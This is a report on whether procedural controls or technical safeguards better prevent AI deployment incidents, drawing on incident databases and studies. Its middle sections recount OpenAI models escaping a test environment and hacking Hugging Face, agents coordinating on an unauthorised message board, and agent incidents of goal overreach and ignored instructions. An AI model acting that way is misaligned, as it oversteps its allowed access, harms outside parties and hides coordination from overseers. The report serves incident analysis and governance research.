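# Procedural controls and technical safeguards: which better prevents AI deployment incidents?

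## What counts as a procedural control, a technical safeguard and a deployment incident

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems have two broad ways to keep those systems from doing harm. They can use procedural controls, which are rules for people to follow, such as a review before a new model goes live, and technical safeguards, which are limits built into the software or hardware, such as an automatic brake. Most use both. When a system causes harm anyway, investigators ask whether better procedural controls or better technical safeguards would have prevented it. To answer, they need to know which type each control was, and a control's name often doesn't make that clear.

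A *procedural control* is a rule or routine that works only if people carry it out, such as a review, a sign-off, an audit or an escalation to a manager. A *technical safeguard* is a feature of software or hardware that blocks or limits a harmful action without waiting for a person. A control that needs someone to act at the moment of danger is procedural, however much machinery surrounds it. A technical safeguard still depends on people at other times. For example, people must design, fit and maintain an automatic brake, but nobody has to act for it to work when the car ahead stops.

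Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe a pair of robots that illustrate the difference. One behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The other detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Take the people out of the room and only the second robot stops. (Whether the worker counts as a control at all depends on the site. If a rule put someone there to watch, the rescue was procedural. If the worker happened to be walking past, it was luck.)

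### Four harder cases

Suppose a software agent must ask a person for approval before it deletes a database. The pause is a technical safeguard because the software won't delete the database if nobody answers. The person's decision is a procedural control, since once they click "yes", their judgement is the only protection left. A tired reviewer who approves everything has in effect removed that control. If the software goes ahead after a minute without an answer, the prompt is no longer a technical safeguard.

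A release system that refuses any unsigned model combines a technical safeguard with a procedural control. The software enforces the refusal without anyone having to act, but the review behind the signature is procedural because it depends on people doing it properly. A digital signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The software will therefore accept a model even if the manager who signed it did so without reading.

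A monitor that pages an engineer is almost entirely software, but it fails the test for a technical safeguard. It may detect trouble within a second, but if the engineer sleeps through the page, the harm continues. Detection is the technical part, and everything after it is procedural. Engineers could make it a technical safeguard by having the monitor suspend the system automatically, but then every false alarm would interrupt the system.

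The stop button is also a procedural control. Even if its circuit cuts power with perfect reliability, it works only after someone has noticed the danger, decided to act and reached the button. Some train cabs have a handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go of it. The hardware is similar, but the handle is a technical safeguard because the train stops when the driver does nothing.

Mixtures like these are common in AI services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes providers' monitoring as a series of layers. Automated classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones re-examine whatever the first layer flagged, and others search stored logs. People then have to separate real problems from false alarms, which can be a lot of work when there are many alerts. People also detect some incidents themselves. In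 an analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Even when people and software are closely entangled, the test is useful, and it works best on the parts of a control, one at a time. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute comes close to rejecting any such separation. It argues that human, material, technical and social components produce harm together, and that fixing one component's hazards may not reduce the harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, after which the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. This is a good reason not to credit or blame one control for a whole outcome, but a weaker reason to stop distinguishing controls, since anyone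 repairing the arrangement still has to know which parts depend on a person.

### Five kinds of control

Three kinds of procedural control and two kinds of technical safeguard cover most of what investigators find.

*Pre-release review* is an assessment that can approve, change or block a system or an update before anyone uses it. An assessment that cannot block a release does not count. *Human oversight* means people watching or approving a system's actions while it runs. *Alarm response* is what people do after a monitor flags a problem.

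Technical safeguards include hard limits and filters. A *hard limit* makes an action impossible, for instance by withholding a permission. It applies regardless of a request's merits, so nobody can argue their way past it, but it stops legitimate uses along with harmful ones. A *filter* scores each input or output and blocks or flags those it rates as dangerous. It can let legitimate uses through, but its ratings will sometimes be wrong.

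| Kind | When it works | If nobody acts at the moment of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | Before release | The system goes out unreviewed, unless software holds it back |
| Human oversight | During operation | The action goes ahead, unless software waits for approval |
| Alarm response | During operation | The harm continues |
| Hard limit | Engineers usually set it before release; it takes effect during operation | The action stays impossible |
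| Filter | During operation | It still blocks what it scores as dangerous; a filter that only flags leaves the rest to alarm response |

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is hard to classify. Refusal works without anyone watching, so it meets the test for a technical safeguard, but it is a tendency of the model rather than a barrier around it.

### How the division compares with MIT's taxonomy

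Other people have sorted these measures differently. The largest recent attempt comes from a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, went through 13 governance documents from 2023 to 2025 and extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. They sorted these into four categories:

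- operational process, with 295 mitigations (36%), including testing, data governance and monitoring after release;
- governance and oversight, with 248 (30%), including risk management and board structure;
- transparency and accountability, with 171 (21%), including documentation and incident reporting;
- technical and security, with 101 (12%), including infrastructure security and content controls.

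Sixteen fitted nowhere, among them "safety culture" and "avoiding hype".

The taxonomy and the test agree at the extremes, since most technical mitigations work unattended and most governance mitigations are things that people must do. Only about one mitigation in eight is technical, but Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency reflects neither importance nor rate of adoption, so the count doesn't show that the field neglects engineering in favor of rules. They also did not evaluate whether any mitigation works. Two of the 13 documents, from the US standards institute NIST and a British government department, supply 373 of the 831 entries, or 45%, so the proportions depend a good deal on how those two bodies write.

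Some categories fall between the two, because they include both procedural controls and technical safeguards. The taxonomy classes content safety controls as technical, but its definition of them covers "technical systems and processes". It classes access management as operational, but this includes both the policy on who may use a system and the verification software that enforces it. Where that software locks out an unverified user, it is a hard limit. Even the board structure category includes rules requiring several people to authorise an action, which a company can write in a handbook or enforce in code. The transparency category is entirely procedural, but it works indirectly, since a published risk report helps only if it leads somebody to act differently later.

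The mismatch arises because the categories partly reflect what a measure is aimed at, which can differ from what carries it out. An audit of a model, for example, is aimed at technology but carried out by auditors. One scheme the team tried divided measures into technical and socio-technical, according to whether they were aimed at the model or at human behaviour. The team ended up combining elements of that split with the stages of a system's life, because the combination accommodated the most mitigations. Labels can also be applied very broadly. In an earlier draft, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the team cautioned that an organisation might take nearly any action on AI risk and believe, or claim, that it was doing "risk management".

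### Incidents and near misses

A *deployment incident* is a harm or near miss in which an AI system in real use played a necessary part, though it need not be the only cause. A *near miss* is a dangerous event that someone or something interrupted before harm occurred. To judge whether the system's part was necessary, Atherton and McGregor have their editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, the harm would probably have happened anyway, so the leak is not an AI incident.

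There is no agreed definition of either term. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on "incident" as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. The two best-known public collections differ on exactly this point. The AI Incident Database, an archive that editors compile from public reports, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs its own monitor of news coverage, reserves the word for actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, list the kinds that qualify:

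- injury or harm to health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly have led to an incident, such as a near miss, is an "AI hazard". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept the definitions of both incident and hazard.

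The difference has legal consequences. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" mainly by whether harm has occurred. Providers must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, but a near miss falls outside the definition.

How near misses are counted matters especially for comparing controls, because a control that works turns a would-be incident into a near miss. For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor require that something independent of the system prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not normally qualify. A near miss is therefore recorded if a worker cuts a robot's power to prevent harm, but usually not if the robot stops itself. As a result, a count of near misses in the database would include rescues by bystanders but very few by software. Some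 procedural successes may also be excluded, since the guide allows an "AI system" to include its human operators and workflows, and a reviewer whose job is to catch errors could then count as built in. The OECD's hazard category has no such restriction, but it is much broader and includes AI-related risks that nobody had to interrupt.

### A test that harmed an outside company

The words "in real use" also need to be checked against a case in which a test harmed another company. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

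The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database both list the case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels it an "incident" on the grounds that a malfunction during testing directly led to the attack. That reasoning carries little authority on its own, because language models classify the monitor's entries (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). It does fit the written definition, which covers a system's development as well as its use and counts financial and reputational damage to an organisation as harm to property. The AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page, which covers one of the systems involved, lists the event as Incident 1604. The database's editors normally exclude failures that stay within testing, but this one extended beyond it.

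The law is less clear. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. California's SB 53 counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer as a "critical safety incident", unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skill is such an evaluation.

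The case counts as a deployment incident, though a borderline one, because the models were acting on another company's working systems, and the intrusion was just as serious even though it began as a test. On a strict reading, a model under test is not in real use and the case belongs to development, but where the consequences fell is a better criterion. If the models had stayed inside the test environment, the AI Incident Database would have had no incident to record, and the OECD would have counted at most a hazard. The case is also hard to interpret as evidence about pre-release review, because evaluations of this sort normally inform such a review, and here the evaluation was itself the source of the danger.

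## What incident databases can and cannot show about prevention

A control prevented an incident if harm would have followed without it, which nobody can observe directly. A filter that blocks a dangerous request, for example, prevents nothing if the model would have refused the request anyway. The claim that a missing control would have stopped an actual harm is equally hypothetical. Incident databases hold harms and a few near misses, so they mostly record occasions when every control failed or was absent.

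### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI service encounters 1,000 events in a year that would each cause harm if nothing stopped them. A filter blocks 950, human reviewers catch 30 of the remaining 50, and the last 20 cause harm and become public. Anyone who looks up those 20 incidents will find that both the filter and the reviewers failed every time, even though the filter blocked 95% of these events and the reviewers caught 60% of those that reached them.

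A second hypothetical company also meets 1,000 dangerous events but relies on reviewers alone, who catch 600 and miss 400. A database covering both companies holds 420 incidents. Review failed in all 420 and the filter in only 20, so counting failures would rank the filter far ahead. That ranking is correct here, but the counts don't support it, because only the first company had a filter that could fail. If the second company had met 20,000 dangerous events and its reviewers had caught 19,600, the database would look the same, but review alone would have let through only 2% of dangerous events, the same share as the first company with both controls.

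Once the number of dangerous events is known, the comparison is easy. If reviewers catch 60% of whatever reaches them, the four possible arrangements give these results:

| Controls in place | Incidents per 1,000 dangerous events |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Review only | 400 |
| Filter only | 50 |
| Filter and review | 20 |

Even here, the number of events a control blocks is not the number of incidents it prevents. If the first company removed its filter, incidents would rise from 20 to 400, so the filter prevents 380 incidents, not 950. Reviewers would have caught the other 570. If the company removed its reviewers instead, incidents would rise from 20 to 50, so the reviewers prevent 30. Together the two controls prevent 980, and the 570 missing from the separate totals are events that either control alone would have stopped. The fixed 60% is also a generous assumption, because events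 that get past a filter may be subtler, and reviewers may tire more when facing 1,000 cases than when facing 50.

A record of failures can still settle some questions. One verified case is enough to refute a claim that a hard limit makes an action impossible. If a filter was never claimed to be perfect, though, even 20 cases reveal little about how well it works. Engineers can also learn from cases how a control failed, and can often repair it without knowing how often it fails.

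### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports the database held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent a single report, and the most prolific were current or former editors.

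The OECD's automated monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models classify the clusters, and another model then uses three of the articles to fill in details such as the type of harm and its severity. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event and generates the details when it adds the entry. Journalists rarely know by then why a control failed, and the OECD warns that the system is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the articles' accuracy, and it acknowledges that its entries probably cover only a subset of incidents. It plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which should contain more about causes.

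In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to a count by MIT's AI Incident Tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD monitor is much larger. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 7,027 entries from it, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, and 1,478 from AIAAIC, which covers controversies as well as incidents. All 9,705 entries came from publicly available news.

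These totals don't measure how much harm AI has done, partly because incidents differ in how many harms they cover. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many people. They estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

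A raw count also mixes three quantities that Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to separate: how readily people report incidents, how widely companies deploy the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A safeguard is meant to reduce the last, but the count can rise because of the other two even when the safeguard is working well. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD is careful to treat the monitor's figures as patterns of media coverage.

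News coverage is uneven too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that relying on news reports favours sudden and legally visible events over slow harms such as growing dependency. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases built on media reports also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. If those companies are also more likely to use filters, the databases will overrepresent filter failures relative to failures at smaller firms that have only a review routine.

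### What the entries contain about causes

Few entries in the AI Incident Database include a technical diagnosis. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database held more than 750 incidents and that annotators had coded 188 of them, about a quarter, for the causes of failure. Annotators label each cause "known" or "potential" and keep the passage and reasoning behind the label so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade it.

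This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty that may be permanent. Paeth and colleagues call the link between system and harm "inherently counterfactual", and they expect some facts to remain unknown even if the law required reporting, because logs can be incomplete or destroyed. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know the cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could offer only a hypothesis about why.

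The coding scheme covers technical causes, which do not include a skipped review or an ignored alarm. A tally of its labels would therefore lean towards technical explanations whatever had happened, which would bias a comparison between procedural controls and technical safeguards. Other databases offer less data on causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which presents a new collection for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), finds that fields for causes are optional in the AI Incident Database and not explicit in the OECD monitor or AIAAIC. Editors of the new registry must record the mechanism of each failure, or mark it as missing where the reports don't support an answer.

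Coders can also distort the results by choosing one cause per incident. The study of incidents involving children did this, with the caveat that its figures show only the failure closest to the harm. In the worked example, a coder following that rule would probably assign all 20 of the first company's incidents to human review, the last control to fail, and none to the filter.

Developers could fill many of these gaps. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents since the tagging began, and for 48 of the 962 incidents overall. A statement counts as a response if it only acknowledges the incident, so companies may have explained the cause of even fewer incidents.

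Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim, which was to help developers learn from failures as aviation does. They use it instead to study who answers for harm. Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few formal responses or none, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the greatest demand for a response and for new laws. Organisations that suffered harm tended to get more substantial answers than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post, but this finding is tentative because there were so few responses. If the pattern is real, what outsiders learn about a failed control depends partly on whether the harm fell on an organisation or an individual.

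### Why companies and governments have not pooled their records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to find the cause of an agent's failure: logs of its activity, including its written reasoning; documentation of the system and access to it; and details of the tools it used. In many cases this information exists, but companies hold it, and public databases do not systematically collect any of it.

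Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would each collect incidents and share them in a federated system. Eight years later, that system does not exist. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) mainly blames liability. A plaintiff must establish harm to sue for damages, and a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand over that account in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies do keep complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

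McGregor argues that collecting incident reports is politically difficult for governments, since a public register of harms increases the liabilities of powerful firms. Registers of security flaws are politically easier because most people see them as serving both companies and the public. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, and advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. The advice to companies could make products safer, but it would not help outsiders compare controls.

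Compulsory reporting has not solved the problem so far. Under the EU AI Act, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nothing obliges those authorities to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and does not require public disclosure either. Both laws require reports only of failures, so nobody has to report the 950 events a filter blocked.

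### Company post-mortems and independent investigations

A company investigating itself has the logs and the staff, and it may know how many similar events its controls stopped, but it also decides what to write about. OpenAI published a technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger TheZvi (2026) credited the report with good practical steps on training, supervision and infrastructure, but found little self-reflection about decision-making or safety culture. If this one critic's judgement is fair, the report is thinnest on procedural controls, and a reader using it to compare them with technical safeguards would get a lopsided account.

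The independent investigation of the same attack had a different gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the agents' reasoning, and established that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's own account would have been less credible on these points.

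But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and July 13. Greenblatt (2026) explained in a post under the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned remedies. The team also did not check OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. The investigators took no payment and had unusually close access to the evidence, but their remit did not cover which control would have stopped the attack, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of that.

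Anthropic had similar power over a recent outside review of a risk assessment, rather than of an incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expect different terms in future. The unused veto did not harm this review, but readers cannot know how many critical reviews such terms discourage.

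Transport offers a better model. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study could identify 24 sources of risk, organisational and cultural as well as technical, because regulatory bodies had published detailed investigations. Most entries in the AI Incident Database lack comparable investigations.

On July 28, 2026, a month before its report on the attack, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace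 the behaviour to particular training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

METR wants researchers investigating an incident to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower early ones to publish basic facts sooner. The August investigation fell well short of this because investigators had six days and could not run the internal model behind most of the activity.

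METR mainly wants to know why models misbehave, not which control would have stopped them, but the access it asks for would help answer both questions. Researchers who can recreate an incident could run something close to an experiment, instead of guessing whether a safeguard would have prevented it. They could rerun the model repeatedly with and without the safeguard and count how often the harm recurs.

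### Study designs from weakest to strongest

Investigators could compare the two kinds of control in five ways. In order of how well each can show that a control reduced harm, starting with the weakest, they are:

1. Single cases. An investigator can trace how one incident unfolded and argue that a particular control would have stopped it. One case gives no rate, and the incidents that attract investigators are rarely typical.
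2. Coded databases. Researchers label many incidents by cause and count the labels. This reveals recurring weaknesses, but the successes are still missing, and so is the number of dangerous events.
3. Before-and-after comparisons. A company adds a filter and incidents fall. The model, its users or press interest may have changed in the same period. Companies also tend to add controls after an unusually bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway.
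4. Comparisons between deployers. Two companies run similar systems with different controls over the same period, as in the worked example. The danger is that a company with a better filter may also have better reviewers, or more determined attackers.
5. Random assignment. A company assigns accounts or sessions by chance to different controls and counts the harms in each group. Chance makes the groups alike in other respects, apart from random variation, so a large difference in harm is probably due to the controls.

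This order has exceptions. A single case with full logs and repeated test runs can be better evidence of whether one control would have stopped one event than a thousand database entries coded from newspaper articles. Before-and-after comparisons also improve a good deal if analysts estimate use and harm separately, as Mengesha and colleagues do. When use grows while harm per use falls, they class the trend as "mitigating" and take it as a sign that existing safeguards are working, though the trend cannot show which ones.

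Random assignment could reproduce the whole table in the worked example. With 50 dangerous events in each group, about 20 incidents would occur with review alone and about one with both controls, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But if a dangerous event occurs once in 10,000 sessions, each group needs 500,000 sessions. Rare catastrophes would require too many sessions for this to be practical, and no responsible company would turn off a safeguard against serious harm to run an experiment.

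A company can test new controls without removing the ones it already has. If it is introducing an extra control in stages, it can choose at random who gets it first. It can also run a new filter silently, scoring requests without blocking them. This shows what the filter would have caught, but not how attackers would adapt once it began to block them. To test reviewers, the company can plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. All of these tests require records of dangerous events that never became incidents, and at present only the companies that run the systems can keep those records.

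## What stopped the harm in recorded incidents, and what was missing

Without companies' own records, outsiders can study only the incidents that became public. Sidhu and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as being at an early stage and note that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk. But several recent studies go beyond counting failures to examine how the harm came about, who noticed it, what ended it, and what organisations did afterwards.

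### How often anything stopped the system

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, used 80 incidents to develop coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled some disagreements case by case and the rest with rules registered in advance.

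In 187 incidents AI turned out to be incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of those, or 80%, nothing stopped the system: it kept running, or the harm ran its course. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private decision in 76, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because it was posting racist messages;
- an order from a government agency or executive in 58, as when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes;
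- a court order in 41, as when a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022;
- a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider in 34;
- an automatic technical stop inside the system in 32.

Of these stops, 209 were procedural because a company, agency, court or provider generally had to decide to act, even where someone then switched a system off. Only the 32 automatic stops, 13% of the total, came from technical safeguards.

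The definition of a stop is less clear than it appears from these numbers. The coding rules exclude a withdrawal that follows a completed harm, so a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child is counted as having stopped nothing. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. Like the grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes, the suspension came too late for those already killed, but it may have prevented later crashes.

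Stops were more common when a system acted on its own. They occurred in 32% of incidents involving agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision, such as self-driving cars. They occurred in 23% of incidents for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for other tools. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous, but the data can't show which. The models were also less consistent in classifying autonomy than in classifying what stopped a system.

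### What was missing when nothing did

For each incident in which nothing stopped the harm, the coding also records whether something could have. None was coded as impossible to stop even in principle. This is not very surprising, because one can nearly always imagine somebody turning a system off.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026, a man got caught at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

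In the other 632, a means of stopping the system existed, but something needed to use it was missing. In 506 of these (80%), nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make the operator use it. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, influenced American bail and sentencing decisions for years after journalists had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other body halted its use.

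The remaining 126 cases lacked technology that somebody would have had to build. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white truck because its cameras did not distinguish the truck from a bright sky, and the driver died. No authority could have ordered a stop in time, and the car had no working way to detect the danger.

The overall split hides a reversal, however. Authority was the usual gap for most harms, but technology was the usual gap where the harm was physical or the system agentic:

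| Group | Lacked authority | Lacked technology | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Tools that neither act alone nor assist a decision | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
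| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and reports it as exploratory. The differences are far too large to be chance, but the groups are small and mixed. The 30 agentic systems that lacked technology include 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The 51 physical cases include 18 that involve chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and a chatbot needs quite different safeguards from a car.

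*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a newer collection with more on software agents, catalogues 199 incidents, 72 of which happened in the wild. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72. The most common root causes in the wild were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), followed by goal overreach (10) and disregard of instructions (7). A filter for malicious instructions would have had little to catch in most of these cases. Narrower permissions seem more relevant, although the labels come from short summaries and nobody tested whether they would have prevented the harm. Incidents without an attacker, in the wild or not, rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, so six software agents may soon be a very small sample to draw conclusions from.

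### Coder disagreement and the deepfake rule

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some agreement would occur by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and it came to 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. (Kappa tends to look harsh when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.)

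The models' main disagreement was over whether a stop was available but unused or possible but absent, and they split on this in 273 of the 972 incidents. If an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder can reasonably call the stop available, while another can say that the authority to require it was missing. Such cases were counted as available but unused when no other rule settled them, so some of the 340 stops in that category are there by default.

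Agreement between the models doesn't prove that their coding is accurate, either. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding in five. The finding that most harm went unstopped still seems to hold. Nothing stopped the harm in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout.

The finding that authority was usually missing is less certain. The coding rules treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the reasoning that victims mainly lack a duty on platforms to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. This choice is defensible. The United States, for example, now requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. But the rules also note that nobody can reliably screen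 such content before it spreads, and a reader who gives that more weight would call many of the same gaps technical.

The headline figure depends largely on which reading of this one family of harms is right. Both models cited the deepfake rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez's milder test reversed only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, and the share fell to 68%. Reclassifying all 249 is an extreme case, since a removal duty would have helped some of the people harmed.

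### Stopping a system and preventing harm

These results don't show that procedural controls prevent more harm than technical safeguards do, even though institutions made 209 of the 241 stops and authority was the element most often missing.

Perez studied what stopped a system, usually after it had already hurt someone, which can differ from what would have prevented the harm. An order to remove a fake nude image limits how far it spreads, but a filter in the image generator might have kept anyone from making it. The study would class the gap in that case as legal, even though the better preventive measure was technical. The opposite can also happen. No technology existed in 2016 to stop the Tesla in time, but a rule against using Autopilot on that kind of road would have prevented the crash if the driver had followed it.

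Having the authority to halt a system is also very different from completing a checklist. No number of completed forms would give an agency the power to ground every aircraft of a type, and a company can produce every document a governance framework requires without giving anyone the power to switch off its product. Such powers are rare. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The 506 legal gaps are therefore weak evidence for more reviews and sign-offs, because most of these instruments could require those without changing who has the authority to stop a system.

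Authority also depends on technology, because an order to halt a system is useful only if somebody can carry it out. Perez therefore proposes emergency powers over the firms that supply computing and a legal duty to keep systems stoppable. The law would also require a delay before some actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before it settles, so that a person has time to intervene.

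Finally, as Perez accepts, stops that avert harm without publicity are less likely to enter the database, whereas court orders and grounded aircraft are newsworthy almost by definition. The 32 automatic stops could be a tiny fraction of those that occurred. The comparison between 209 and 32 is useful evidence of how publicly known harms end, but very little evidence of how many harms each kind of control kept from starting.

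### Who noticed the harm

Someone has to learn that something is wrong before anyone can decide to stop a system. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) covers 480 incidents from the same database, dating from 2020 to 2026, and excludes deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and similar cases. The organisation's own monitoring detected the problem in only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

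The team then used automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had met various duties under the EU AI Act, European data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST. For the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system after its release, they found signs of full or partial compliance in 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) and about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly contributes to it directly. They recommend internal monitoring to organisations that can start with only one change.

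The gap is partly built into the measurement. The indicator for the monitoring duty combines keywords about monitoring with the detection method, so an incident that a company's own monitoring caught has already met part of the test and would be expected to score higher. The team reports that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance if detection and compliance were unrelated. That is true, but the indicator relates them by design. The corresponding gap under the NIST framework was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%, and one of the five NIST measures is also based on evidence of monitoring.

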